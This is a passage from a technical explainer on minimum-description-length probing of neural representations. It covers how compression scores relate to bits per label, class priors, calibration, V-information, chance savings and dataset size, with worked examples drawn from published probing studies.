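Raising the score from 1 to 2 saves half of the uniform codelength. Raising it from 10 to 20 saves 5% of the uniform codelength, and raising it from 50 to 100 saves 1%. Equal increases in the score therefore save less as the score rises.

A larger rise in the score can correspond to a smaller saving as a share of the uniform codelength. In Voita and Titov's online results, the score for Penn Treebank tags rises from 29.5 at layer 0 to 53.06 at layer 1, while the score for coreference rises only from 3.4 to 4.0. Yet the coreference improvement saves a further 4.4 percent of the uniform codelength (9 of 203 kilobits), about three times the 1.5 percent saved by the tagging improvement (77 of 5,095 kilobits).

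The tagging improvement is still not trivial. The description length falls from 173 to 96 kilobits, so layer 1 needs little more than half as many bits as layer 0, whereas for coreference the reduction is only 15 percent. For a fixed set of labels, the ratio of two scores is the inverse of the ratio of their description lengths, so 53.06/29.5 and 173/96 are both 1.80. A ratio of scores therefore directly measures how many times shorter one description is than the other, but a difference between scores has to be converted into bits first.

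### Averaging over repeated runs

Researchers often repeat a probing experiment with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices, and report the average score. Because the score is the uniform codelength divided by the description length, the runs with the shortest codes influence this average most. If one run scores 5 and another scores 20 on the same labels, the average score is 12.5. The description length is 20 percent of the uniform codelength in the first run and 5 percent in the second, so the average description length is 12.5 percent of the uniform codelength, which corresponds to a score of 8.

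The spread between runs is also hard to judge from the scores. Orgad and colleagues trained language models to predict people's occupations from their biographies, altered the training data in several ways to reduce gender bias, and probed the models for gender, with ten seeds each time. When they oversampled the data to balance the genders within each occupation, the score was 8.52 ± 2.35. When they removed names and gendered words, it was 1.70 ± 0.14. The first score varies about 17 times as much as the second.

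Gender has two classes here, so the number of bits per label is 1/C. For the oversampled data, scores one spread below and above the average correspond to 0.16 and 0.09 bits per label, a range of 0.07. For the data without names and gendered words, they correspond to 0.64 and 0.54, a range of 0.10. The oversampled result therefore covers a slightly narrower range in bits, although its scores looked far more variable. It does vary more in proportion to its average, by 28 percent compared with 8. The appropriate comparison depends on whether the researcher cares about absolute or proportional differences in bits.

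Dividing the uniform codelength by the average description length across runs avoids the problem. Publishing N, K and the description length of each run would let readers calculate whichever average they need.

### Reversed definitions

Papers differ on which codelength goes in the numerator of the ratio they call "compression." Blier and Ollivier put the description length there, so lower values mean stronger compression. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) print the same formula in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, but they report values such as 23.08 and interpret higher values as more gender information. That fits only the usual definition, which has the description length in the denominator.

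"Compression rate" is also ambiguous. Orgad and colleagues use the term for the uniform codelength divided by the description length, where higher means that gender is easier to extract. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) uses it for a percentage where lower is better. The paper tests how well language models predict newly published text, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Its compression rate is the number of bits needed to encode the text with the model's predictions, as a percentage of the text's original size. Gemma-4-31B, a model with about 31 billion parameters, averages 6.00 percent across 14 kinds of text. The inverse is a ratio of 16.7.

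| Work | Term | What is divided by what | Value when compression is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and Titov | compression | uniform codelength by description length | higher |
| Orgad and colleagues | compression rate | uniform codelength by description length | higher |
| Blier and Ollivier | compression ratio | description length by uniform codelength | lower |
| Tan and colleagues | compression rate | code length by original text size | lower |

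A compression ratio from Tan and colleagues is not comparable with a probe's score, even after inversion. Their original size is 8 bits per byte, the uniform codelength for 256 possible byte values, some of which never occur in valid text. Their code length also leaves out the bits needed to store the model, while a probe's description length includes the extra bits that learning the probe requires. They do avoid the averaging problem, because within each kind of text they sum the code lengths of all documents before dividing by the total size.

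## What a value of one means

A predictor that gives every class the probability 1/K on every example gets a compression score of exactly one. This predictor, the uniform guesser, spends log₂ K bits on each label, whichever class is correct. Under the online code, the first block takes t₁ log₂ K bits and each of the other N − t₁ labels takes log₂ K bits, so

A compression of one means that the probe encodes the labels in as many bits as a uniform code over the K classes. In online coding, the first t₁ of the N labels are sent with the uniform code, which uses log₂ K bits per label. If the probe then assigns probability 1/K to each remaining label, the total codelength is L = t₁ log₂ K + (N − t₁) log₂ K = N log₂ K, and the compression is C = N log₂ K / L = 1.

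The size of the first block cancels, and the later boundaries make no difference because the guesser's predictions never change. The result therefore holds for every N, K, block schedule and sequence of labels. An ordinary probe becomes the uniform guesser if all the weights in its last layer are zero, since softmax turns K equal raw scores into K equal probabilities.

A probe whose predictions vary can also score one. Let g be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the code gave to the correct labels, counting 1/K for each label in the first block. The number of bits per label is then −log₂ g, which gives

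C = log₂ K / log₂(1/g), or g = K^(−1/C).

The score is above one when the geometric mean g is larger than 1/K and below one when it is smaller. In the invented four-class dataset, the score of 2.56 corresponds to a g of 0.58, compared with 0.25 for the uniform guesser. Voita and Titov's score of 53.06 for 45 tags corresponds to a g of 0.93, compared with 0.022 for the uniform guesser.

### Guessing with certainty

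"Guessing" can also mean naming one class at random and treating it as certain. With balanced classes, this guesser is right once in K times. It is no less accurate than a uniform guesser that breaks ties at random, but its codelength is far worse. It gives the named class a probability of one and every other class zero, so each correct guess adds zero bits and the first error adds −log₂ 0, which is infinite. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* defines codelengths this way, with a probability of zero corresponding to an infinite length. This means Alice has no codeword for the label she needs to send. The score is N log₂ K divided by infinity, or zero.

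Softmax never produces an exact zero, so a trained probe can only approach this case. Suppose there are four balanced classes, and a guesser picks one at random, giving it a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. Each label takes 4.99 bits on average, compared with 2 for the uniform code, so the score is about 0.40.

A predictor based on the frequencies of past labels can assign a label zero probability. If the first ten labels all belong to class A, class B gets a probability of zero, and the first B would make the code infinitely long. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) therefore recommends smoothing the counts. Its example for two classes adds half an observation to each, so after ten labels of class A, class B has a probability of 0.5/11 and the first B takes 4.5 bits to encode.

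### Accuracy and calibration

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions made with a probability of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. The next table shows calibrated probes for two balanced classes. Each probe gives the class it predicts the same probability on every example, and Bob has the probe from the start, so the code needs no extra bits for learning it.

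| Accuracy | Bits per label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.811 | 1.23 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 2.13 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 12.4 |

Better prediction raises the score, most steeply near perfect accuracy. All of these scores would be lower if the code length also included the extra bits needed to learn the probe.

The score depends on the probe's confidence as well as its accuracy. In every row of the next table, the probe is right 90 percent of the time, and only the probability it gives to its chosen class changes.

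| Probability given to the chosen class | Bits per label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.795 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 2.13 |
| 99% | 0.677 | 1.48 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| 99.99% | 1.329 | 0.75 |

When a probe assigns 99.9 percent probability to each of its predictions, a correct label takes almost no bits to encode, but an error takes nearly 10. One error in ten is enough to make the code about as long as the uniform code. This probe scores lower than the calibrated probe that is right only 75 percent of the time.

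The score peaks at 90 percent because probabilities that differ from the true ones lengthen the code on average. Grünwald calls this result the information inequality. Statisticians use the term "proper scoring rule" for a score that, like this one, is highest on average at the true probabilities.

Overconfidence is easy to reduce without changing which class a probe predicts. Bornschein and colleagues multiply the network's raw scores by a single positive number before the softmax, and a number below one brings the probabilities closer together. For the probe at 99.9 percent, multiplying by 0.318 lowers its probability to 90 percent and raises the compression score from 1.00 to 2.13, with the same accuracy.

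Bornschein and colleagues start with a multiplier of one and adjust it during transmission. They use each new batch of labels first to evaluate the network, then to move the multiplier one small step, and finally to train the network. Bob can repeat these steps with the labels he has already received, so the correction adds no bits to the message. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) also proposes calibration to reduce the overfitting of large networks in the early blocks of an online code.

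### Scores above one without the representation

A predictor can score above one without using the representation. Suppose 90 percent of the labels belong to one of two classes. The class-prior predictor assigns the classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on every example. Encoding a label then takes 0.469 bits on average, which gives a score of 2.13.

On a 90/10 class split, a predictor that uses only the class prior gets the same compression score as a calibrated probe that is right 90 percent of the time on balanced classes. The probe's compression comes entirely from the representation, while the class-prior predictor would score the same if every representation were replaced with noise. On a 99/1 split, the class-prior predictor scores 12.4.

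Bob does not know the class frequencies at first, but he can learn them using few extra bits. For two classes, coding with the smoothed counts that Grünwald and Roos describe takes about half of log₂ N bits, plus a small constant, more than coding with frequencies known in advance. For 1,000 labels with a 90/10 split, this adds about 5 bits to 469 and lowers the score from 2.13 to 2.11. A probe can also learn the frequencies by adjusting the offsets it adds to its raw scores.

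### Splitting the bits per label

The average cost of a label under the class-prior predictor is the entropy of the labels, written H(Y). It equals log₂ K when the classes are balanced and is smaller otherwise. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the further number of bits per label that an ideal predictor, with unlimited data and computing power, could save by using the representation X. Assuming that each labelled example is an independent draw from the same distribution, the expected number of bits per label is

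L/N = log₂ K − [log₂ K − H(Y)] − I(X;Y) + excess cost per label.

The term in square brackets is the saving from unequal class frequencies. The excess covers every difference between the probe and the ideal predictor, including the extra code length from learning, poor calibration and patterns that the probe cannot represent. The next table breaks down the code length for two invented datasets with two classes each.

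| | Classes split 90/10 | Balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform cost, log₂ K | 1 | 1 |
| Saving from class frequencies | −0.531 | 0 |
| Information in the representation | −0.250 | −0.781 |
| Excess cost | +0.080 | +0.080 |
| Bits per label | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| Score | 3.34 | 3.34 |

The balanced dataset's representation carries more than three times as much information about the labels, but the scores are identical.

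A researcher can calculate H(Y) from the class frequencies and measure L/N, but cannot observe the mutual information and the excess separately. The excess cannot be negative on average, so the gain over the class-prior code is a lower limit on the mutual information, which Voita and Titov write as an inequality. For the two datasets, the gains are 0.17 and 0.70 bits per label, so the representations must carry at least that much information if these averages are representative.

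Voita and Titov mention the class-prior code as a second trivial code, but calculate their scores from the uniform one. Dividing N·H(Y) by the description length instead gives

C_H = C × H(Y) / log₂ K.

On this scale, the class-prior predictor scores one for any class split. The two datasets no longer have similar scores: the skewed one scores 1.57 and the balanced one 3.34. A class that never occurs adds nothing to H(Y), although the first block still takes more bits to encode because of it. For a fixed set of labels, switching baselines multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking of layers or models stays the same.

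The entropy baseline has disadvantages too. It treats the class frequencies as known, but Alice sends the first block as if all classes were equally common. With a 90/10 split and 2 percent of the labels in the first block, even a predictor that used the exact class frequencies for every later block would score 0.98. The baseline also becomes very small when one class dominates. With a 99/1 split, it is only 81 bits for 1,000 labels. A probe that matches the class-prior predictor but needs another 81 bits while it learns would score 0.5 on the entropy scale and 6.2 on the uniform scale. The uniform baseline depends only on N and K, so readers can calculate it without the data.

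### Information a probe can use

Mutual information assumes an ideal predictor, while a probe is a particular kind of classifier with limited abilities. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version of information for limited predictors. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f can receive an input x or no input at all, written ∅, and in both cases it outputs probabilities for the labels. For each case, the definition takes the lowest average cost that any predictor in the family can reach:

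H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

H_V(Y | ∅) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](y)],

where inf stands for the lowest value (or the limit of ever lower values) over all f in V. The V-information is the difference,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The baseline is thus the best predictor that receives no input, rather than the uniform guesser. If the family can output any fixed set of class probabilities, this is the class-prior predictor, and H_V(Y | ∅) = H(Y). A skewed class split therefore adds nothing to V-information, even though it raises the compression score.

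Xu and colleagues require every predictor family V to allow "optional ignorance", meaning that if a predictor in V can output certain probabilities, V must also contain a predictor that outputs them for every input. A linear probe with offsets meets this requirement because its other weights can be zero. The requirement guarantees that V-information is never negative, since the best predictor can always ignore an unhelpful input. V-information is zero when the input and the labels are independent, and it equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor.

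Mutual information and V-information can differ greatly, as encryption shows. If a message is encrypted with RSA and the public key is known, an observer with unlimited computing power could recover the text. The plain and encrypted versions therefore have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. For ordinary language-processing models, however, the encrypted version has V-information close to zero. Decrypting the message makes the information usable to these models and so increases V-information, whereas processing cannot increase mutual information.

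If the output of a network layer depends only on the output of the layer below, it cannot contain more information about the label, in Shannon's sense, than the layer below does. A probe may still score higher on the upper layer because that layer's computation has made the information easier to use.

V-information lets us split the excess code length into two parts. The first is the information that no probe in the family can use, I(X;Y) − I_V(X → Y). The second is the bits used beyond what the family's best probe would need, mostly for learning. Xu and colleagues' definition leaves out the second part because it takes the best predictor as given. The number of examples then affects only how precisely a researcher can estimate V-information, and the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for families of limited complexity. The compression score includes the bits used for learning,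 so it usually grows with N even when V-information stays fixed.

### Scores below one

Published compression scores for gender information in language models include 0.83 and 0.96, which mean that the probe needed more bits than the uniform code. A probe can score below one because it is overconfident, for example if it assigns 99.99 percent probability to choices that are right only 90 percent of the time.

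A probe can also score below one because it finds a real pattern too late to make up for the extra bits used while it was learning. Suppose a dataset has 400 labels in two balanced classes. Alice sends the first 100 with the uniform code, the next 100 at 1.4 bits each and the last 200 at 1.1 bits each. The total is 460 bits, compared with 400 for the uniform code, so the score is 0.87. The final probe, trained on all 400 labels, might need only 0.9 bits for each new label, which is less than the uniform code's one bit.

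V-information cannot be negative, yet a trained probe can do worse than the uniform guesser, because training may not find a good predictor even when the family contains one. With few training examples, a probe may fit accidental patterns when it would do better to ignore the representation. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes pointwise V-information, the reduction in code length for a single label, which is negative when the model would predict that label better without the input. With a 90/10 split, for instance, a probe that gives a common label a probability of 0.5 needs 1 bit to encode it, compared with 0.152 bits for the class-prior predictor.

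Alice can limit the extra code length by falling back on the uniform code. If she tells Bob before each of the last two blocks whether she will use the probe or the uniform code, she adds 2 bits, but the 400 labels take 402 bits instead of 460, and the score rises to 0.995. Grünwald and Roos describe a related method, the switch distribution, which starts with a simple predictor and changes to a more complex one. It uses at most about 2 log₂ N bits more than switching at the best possible moment, or 20 bits for 1,000 labels. Safeguards like these make a score far below one impossible on a large dataset. When a code lacks them, such a score mainly shows that the probe's training suited the data badly.

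### Scores of one with information present

A probe can score one even when the representation contains information about the property. The overconfident probe that gives its choices 99.9 percent probability scores 1.00, although those choices carry 0.531 bits of information about each label. A probe can also score one because the bits it saves late in the transmission equal the bits it loses early on. If the first block contained the whole dataset, every probe would score one, because Alice would send every label with the uniform code.

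The representation may also contain the information in a form the probe cannot read. Suppose two of the numbers in a representation are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The representation determines the label completely, but a linear probe can only add up weighted inputs, and any weights that help with some of the four combinations hurt with others. It does best by giving both classes a probability of 0.5 every time, which gives a compression of one. A probe with a small hidden layer can learn the rule perfectly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a representation encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form and has high mutual information but low usable information.

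With unequal classes, a score of one is a poor result for the probe. On a 90/10 split, the class-prior predictor, which ignores the representation and uses only the class frequencies, scores 2.13. A probe that scores one uses 0.531 more bits per label than that predictor.

### When a score above one could be luck

Even if the labels have nothing to do with the representation, a code may save a few bits by chance. The no-hypercompression inequality limits how often this can happen. Suppose that the labels are uniform and independent, both of each other and of the representation, and that Alice and Bob choose their code before anyone sees the labels. The probability of saving at least m bits compared with the uniform code is then

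P(N log₂ K − L ≥ m) ≤ 2^−m.

The reason is easiest to see with bets, which Grünwald and Roos mention as another way to interpret codelength. Suppose Alice starts with one coin and bets on each label at fair odds, so money on the correct class is multiplied by K and the rest is lost. She always divides all her money among the classes in proportion to the probe's probabilities. If the probe gives the correct class probability p, her money is multiplied by Kp. After N labels she has 2^(N log₂ K − L) coins, so every bit saved doubles her money, and she breaks even if the probe guesses uniformly.

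If the labels are uniform and independent of the representation, the expected outcome stays at one coin under any betting strategy. The chance of finishing with 2^m coins or more is therefore at most 2^−m, because a larger chance would push the expected outcome above one coin. This is Markov's inequality, which *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) uses to derive the result.

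The argument covers the online code because any method that predicts labels one at a time defines a probability for each complete sequence of labels. The argument holds for any N, but the same score means a different number of saved bits for different dataset sizes. The next table gives the figures for two classes.

| N | Bits saved at a score of 1.02 | Largest probability of saving that much by chance | Score needed to save 10 bits |
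|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | about 1 in 4 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | about 1 in 800,000 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 196 | less than 10⁻⁵⁸ | 1.001 |

A score of 1.02 is thus weak evidence that the labels depend on the representation at all when there are 100 labels, but very strong evidence when there are 1,000. Even with 10,000 labels, the saving is only 2 percent of the uniform codelength.

Grünwald and Roos point out that 2^−m works as a cautious p-value, the standard measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. It usually understates the evidence slightly, but unlike many standard tests, it stays valid when researchers look at one result and then decide to collect more data. If they save 6 bits on the first dataset and 5 on a second, they can add the savings, and the limit becomes 2^−11, or about 1 in 2,000.

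The code must not depend on the labels it will encode. Grünwald notes that once the data are known, one can always design a code that sends them as the single digit 1. A researcher who tries 32 probes and reports the best score creates a milder version of this problem. The limit on the probability must then be multiplied by 32, which cancels 5 of the saved bits. Using a separate development set to decide when to stop training does not cause this problem, provided its labels are independent of those in the message.

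Most linguistic properties have unevenly distributed labels. With a 90/10 split, a code can save more than 500 bits on 1,000 labels by using the class frequencies alone, which is no evidence that the representation matters. The relevant hypothesis is that the labels are independent of the representation but have some unknown class frequencies. This hypothesis is composite, meaning that it covers many distributions. *Safe Testing* (2019) warns that the usual codelength comparisons may lose their guarantee for composite hypotheses. According to *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (2025), a researcher can still treat a codelength difference as a measure of significance, but cannot choose the baseline code freely.

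For class frequencies, the observed entropy is a safe baseline. N·H(Y), calculated from the observed counts, is never longer than the code based on the true frequencies, because the observed frequencies fit those labels at least as well. A probe that beats this baseline by m bits therefore beats the code based on the true frequencies by at least m bits, and the chance of that is again at most 2^−m. With 1,000 labels split 90/10, the baseline is 469 bits. A probe that needs 449 bits saves 20, which would happen by chance less than once in a million. Its ordinary score is 2.23, only slightly above the class-prior predictor's 2.13.

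All these limits also assume that the labels are independent. If a dataset contains ten passages about the same person, all with the same gender label, a probe can learn to recognise the person from some of the passages and save bits on the others. Hewitt and Liang deliberately break this assumption in their control tasks by giving every occurrence of a word the same random tag, and such labels can compress well.

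## How the score depends on dataset size

A longer list of labels takes more bits to send, so the description length depends partly on the number of labels. The compression score removes this effect by dividing the uniform codelength by the description length. Suppose a probe for four classes needs 0.5 bits per label, however many labels came before. With 1,000 labels, the description length is 500 bits and the uniform codelength is 2,000 bits. With 10,000 labels, they are 5,000 and 20,000 bits. The score is 4 in both cases.

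N cancels here only because the number of bits per label is constant. Under the online code, a real probe needs more bits for the early labels than for the later ones because it has had fewer labels to learn from. As the dataset grows, the average number of bits per label therefore falls and the score rises.

### The learning cost that remains

Let h be the number of bits per label that the probe would need after training on unlimited data. Let S(N) be the learning cost, measured here as the bits spent on N labels beyond hN. The description length is then hN + S(N), and the score is

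C(N) = log₂ K / (h + S(N)/N).

N now appears only in the term S(N)/N, the learning cost per label. If the learning cost grew in proportion to N, this term and the score would both be constant. Usually the cost grows more slowly, so the term shrinks as N increases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* shows that if the regret (the learning cost relative to a fixed model) grows more slowly than N, the codelength per label converges to the fixed model's loss. Yang and colleagues call a code universal if it is nearly as short as the code that uses the best-fitting parameters, chosen after seeing the data.

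For simple statistical models, the extra code length due to learning, S(N), is about ½ log₂ N bits per parameter. For a model with 100 parameters, this gives S(N) = 50 log₂ N. The next table applies this formula to four classes (log₂ K = 2), with h = 0.2 and h = 0.

| N | Learning cost in bits | Learning cost per label | Score if h = 0.2 | Score if h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 498 | 0.498 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
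| 10,000 | 664 | 0.066 | 7.5 | 30.1 |
| 100,000 | 830 | 0.008 | 9.6 | 241 |
| 1,000,000 | 997 | 0.001 | 9.95 | 2,007 |

With h = 0.2, the score approaches 2/0.2 = 10 as the number of labels grows. It more than doubles between 1,000 and 10,000 labels, although the representation, the property and the probe are the same. Beyond 100,000 labels it hardly changes, because the extra code length per label from learning is small compared with h.

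With h = 0, the probe eventually predicts every label with certainty, and the learning cost makes up the whole description length. The score then never levels off, growing about eightfold for each tenfold increase in N, so a high value may reflect the size of the dataset more than the representation. Real probes rarely reach h = 0, but part-of-speech probes come fairly close, at about 0.1 bits per tag. Scores therefore depend most on N for the properties that are easiest to predict.

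The logarithmic formula may underestimate the learning cost of a real probe. *Excess Description Length* cites a weaker guarantee, that regret grows no faster than the square root of N, for standard online learning methods with convex losses, which include the loss of a linear probe. If the learning cost is again 498 bits at N = 1,000 but grows in proportion to the square root of N, then with h = 0.2 the score is 5.6 at 10,000 labels and 8.0 at 100,000, compared with 7.5 and 9.6 in the table. The paper gives no rate for neural networks. A researcher therefore can't correct a published score for dataset size from N alone, and has to measure how the probe's loss falls as the dataset grows.

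The score also depends on the block schedule. If the first block is a fixed percentage of the data, the extra bits needed to encode it grow in proportion to N, so the extra bits per label don't shrink as the dataset grows. With a first block of 2 percent, as in the gender experiments of Orgad and colleagues, the uniform code adds 0.036 bits per label to the example with h = 0.2, and the score tends to 8.5 instead of 10. With h = 0, the score levels off at its upper limit, N/t₁.

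Comparing published scores for datasets of different sizes doesn't isolate the effect of N, because the experiments differ in other ways too. Voita and Titov probed ELMo for parts of speech on two corpora, the larger of which has more than twice as many tags. The online score was higher on the larger corpus for layer 1 (58.8, up from 53.06) and layer 2 (52.3, up from 44.3), but lower for layer 0 (24.5, down from 29.5). The two experiments also differed in their text, probes, tag sets and how ELMo was trained.

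The seven properties in their second experiment have the same problem. Relations between nouns, which have the lowest score, also have by far the smallest dataset. Its first block contains only about seven labels, although the property has 19 classes. Some of the low score must come from the lack of training data, but the published figures don't show how much.

### The loss-data curve

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) study this dependence in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. They train a probe on training sets of different sizes and plot its average loss on new examples against the number of training examples. They call the result the loss-data curve. Each of the usual measures of a representation corresponds to a point on this curve or an area bounded by it. So do the two measures they propose, which depend on a tolerance ε that the researcher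 chooses.

| Measure | What it is on the curve |
|---|---|
| Validation loss | the height of the curve at N examples |
| Mutual information | the height the curve approaches with unlimited data, if the probe can represent the true probabilities (a lower height means more information) |
| Description length | the area under the curve from 0 to N |
| ε sample complexity | the number of examples at which the curve first falls to ε |
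| Surplus description length | the area below the curve and above a horizontal line at ε |

In the same picture, the uniform codelength is the area of a rectangle with width N and height log₂ K, and the compression score is that area divided by the area under the curve. Adding another label raises the score if the curve's current height is below its average height so far, which is always true for a probe that keeps improving.

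### When the best representation changes

If two loss-data curves cross, one representation is better for small datasets and the other for large ones. Whitney and colleagues construct an example in which this must happen. Each input is a string of d random bits. A fixed secret string marks some of the positions, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the marked bits are 1. The two representations are the raw input and a copy of the label that is wrong with probability α.

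A probe given the noisy copy can be right with probability 1 − α from the start but can never do better, whereas a probe given the raw input must first learn which positions the secret string marks. Each labelled example gives one linear equation in d unknowns, so once the probe has d independent examples, it can solve for the string by Gaussian elimination and predict every later label correctly.

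The paper doesn't calculate codelengths for this example, but they are easy to work out for d = 100 and α = 0.1. With the noisy copy, each label takes 0.469 bits, ignoring the few bits needed to learn α. With the raw input, suppose the probe gives both classes a probability of 0.5 unless the earlier labels already determine the answer. Each label that isn't already determined takes 1 bit and removes one of the 100 unknowns, and the rest take no bits, so the total can't exceed 100 bits.

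| N | Bits with the noisy copy | Bits with the raw input | Score with the noisy copy | Score with the raw input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 50 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| 213 | 100 | 100 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 469 | 100 | 2.13 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 4,690 | 100 | 2.13 | 100 |

The noisy copy has almost no learning cost but a final loss of 0.469 bits, while the raw input has a learning cost of 100 bits and a final loss of zero. In general, if the learning costs of two representations A and B have levelled off at S_A and S_B, and their final losses are h_A and h_B, the scores cross at

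N* = (S_A − S_B) / (h_B − h_A).

In the parity example, the raw input gets ahead at 100/0.469, or about 213 labels. The result also depends on the probe. A linear probe can't learn the rule when the secret string marks two or more positions, so with that probe the raw input would never get ahead.

Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with real data. They trained probes with two hidden layers of 512 units to recognise MNIST's handwritten digits from three representations: the last hidden layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10's photographs, the raw pixels, and eight numbers from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate the digit images from a short code without using their labels. For each representation, they measured the loss at 20 dataset sizes between 10 and 50,000, with eight runs at each size. Each run used new starting weights and a new random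 sample of the training images.

The paper states codelengths in nats, which use natural logarithms, so the uniform codelength for N labels over ten digits is N ln 10, or 138.2 nats for 60 labels and 46,968 nats for 20,398 labels. The scores below are calculated from these values and do not appear in the paper.

| Representation | Description length, N = 60 | Score, N = 60 | Description length, N = 20,398 | Score, N = 20,398 |
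|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 features | 122.75 | 1.13 | 1,607.95 | 29.2 |
| Raw pixels | 147.34 | 0.94 | 3,876.88 | 12.1 |
| Autoencoder | 93.80 | 1.47 | 3,360.49 | 14.0 |

If the published lengths were in bits after all, every score would be 1.44 times as high, and the ranking would be the same.

With 60 labels, the autoencoder has the highest score. With 20,398 labels, the CIFAR-10 features score twice as high as the autoencoder and 26 times as high as they did with 60, although the task, the classes and the representation are unchanged. The raw pixels score below one at first but reach 12.1 with more data, so their low initial score doesn't mean that they carry no usable information about the digits.

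All three scores are still rising at 20,398 labels, because each validation loss is below the average description length per label so far. The losses are 0.05 nats for the CIFAR-10 features, 0.11 for the pixels and 0.14 for the autoencoder. If they stayed at these values, the scores would approach about 46, 21 and 16 as more labels were added, so the pixels would also overtake the autoencoder. The pixels already have the lower validation loss, but because of their higher losses early on, their total description length is still 516 nats longer. At the present losses, they would need another 13,000 to 26,000 labels to match the autoencoder's score. The range is wide because the paper gives the losses to only two decimal places.

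When two representations' learning curves cross, their ranking by description length changes later than their ranking by validation loss, because description length adds up the loss over the whole curve. This helps if the researcher wants to reward fast learning, but the representation with the higher score may already be worse at predicting the next label.

The second experiment uses Penn Treebank tags and the three layers of ELMo, with Voita and Titov's code, probe and training settings. Whitney and colleagues measured the loss at ten dataset sizes, with four runs at each. The ranking of the layers again changed as the dataset grew, both by validation loss and by description length. Voita and Titov had found the ranking by description length to be stable across five random seeds, which suggests that it wasn't due to chance. But all five runs used the full dataset, so they didn't test whether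 the ranking would change with dataset size.

These reversals also occur in the compression score. At any N, all representations of the same dataset have the same uniform codelength, so the one with the shortest description length always has the highest score.

Whether a reversal in the ranking is a fault depends on the question being asked. For someone who has 60 labelled digits and will never get more, the autoencoder is the better choice. But researchers who use probes usually want to know how easily a property can be extracted from a model's representations. Their N is often the size of whichever corpus was available, so a ranking that would change with a larger corpus is hard to interpret as a fact about the model.

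### Fixing the loss instead of the data

Whitney and colleagues propose to choose a target loss in advance and measure how much data the probe needs to reach it. Let ℓ(n) be the expected loss of a probe trained on n examples, and let ε be the tolerance, the highest loss that counts as solving the task. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that is enough:

εSC = min { n : ℓ(n) ≤ ε }.

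The surplus description length adds up the loss above the tolerance:

SDL = Σ max(0, ℓ(n) − ε), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, ….

The sum has no upper limit, but if the loss stays below ε from some point on, further examples add nothing to the sum. Neither measure then depends on the size of the dataset, provided it is large enough to bring the loss below ε. If the dataset is too small, the researcher can report only a lower bound. The next table gives the MNIST results with 20,398 labels.

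| Measure | Tolerance in nats | CIFAR-10 features | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus description length (nats) | 1 | 65 | 93 | 41 |
| Surplus description length (nats) | 0.2 | 153 | 800 | 279 |
| Sample complexity (examples) | 1 | 60 | 147 | 38 |
| Sample complexity (examples) | 0.2 | 884 | 8,322 | 3,395 |

With only 60 labels, the values for the CIFAR-10 features and the autoencoder at a tolerance of 1 already matched those in the table. For the pixels at that tolerance, and for all three representations at 0.2, the 60 labels gave only lower limits. For example, the autoencoder's surplus at a tolerance of 0.2 was "more than 81.8". A compression score calculated from the same labels doesn't indicate whether more labels are needed.

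The ranking still isn't unique, but it now depends on the tolerance ε instead of N. The autoencoder is best on both measures at a tolerance of 1, and the CIFAR-10 features are best at 0.2. A loss of 1 nat corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.37 for the correct digit, and 0.2 nats to 0.82, so the autoencoder needs less data to reach a rough classifier and the CIFAR-10 features need less to reach a good one. Whitney and colleagues consider this an improvement because the researcher has to state the tolerance and can defend it, whereas the older measures leave the dataset size as an unstated assumption.

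They say that the right tolerance depends on the problem, which leaves researchers who study representations without an obvious choice. Someone building a digit reader may know what error is acceptable, but no practical need determines how low a probe's loss must be to count as "solving" part-of-speech tagging. The tolerance also can't be lower than the loss the probe can eventually reach, which nobody knows in advance.

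In the four-class example with h = 0.2 and a learning cost of 50 log₂ N, the loss after n examples is about 0.2 + 72/n bits. The sample complexity is about 720 examples for a tolerance ε of 0.3 and 7,200 for a tolerance of 0.21. If the tolerance is 0.2, the probe never reaches it, and the surplus description length is infinite because 50 log₂ N grows without limit. Small changes in ε near the final loss therefore cause large changes in sample complexity.

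*Excess Description Length* raises a related objection to the version of surplus description length that uses the best possible loss as its baseline. That loss may be unknown, and the definition assumes effectively unlimited data. Excess description length avoids both problems by using the final model's test loss as its baseline, but that loss falls as the dataset grows, so the baseline changes with N. The excess is never larger than the surplus, and approaches it only if the final model comes close to the best possible loss. Researchers can also avoid needing to know the best loss by using a tolerance they choose as the baseline, as long as they have enough data to reach it.

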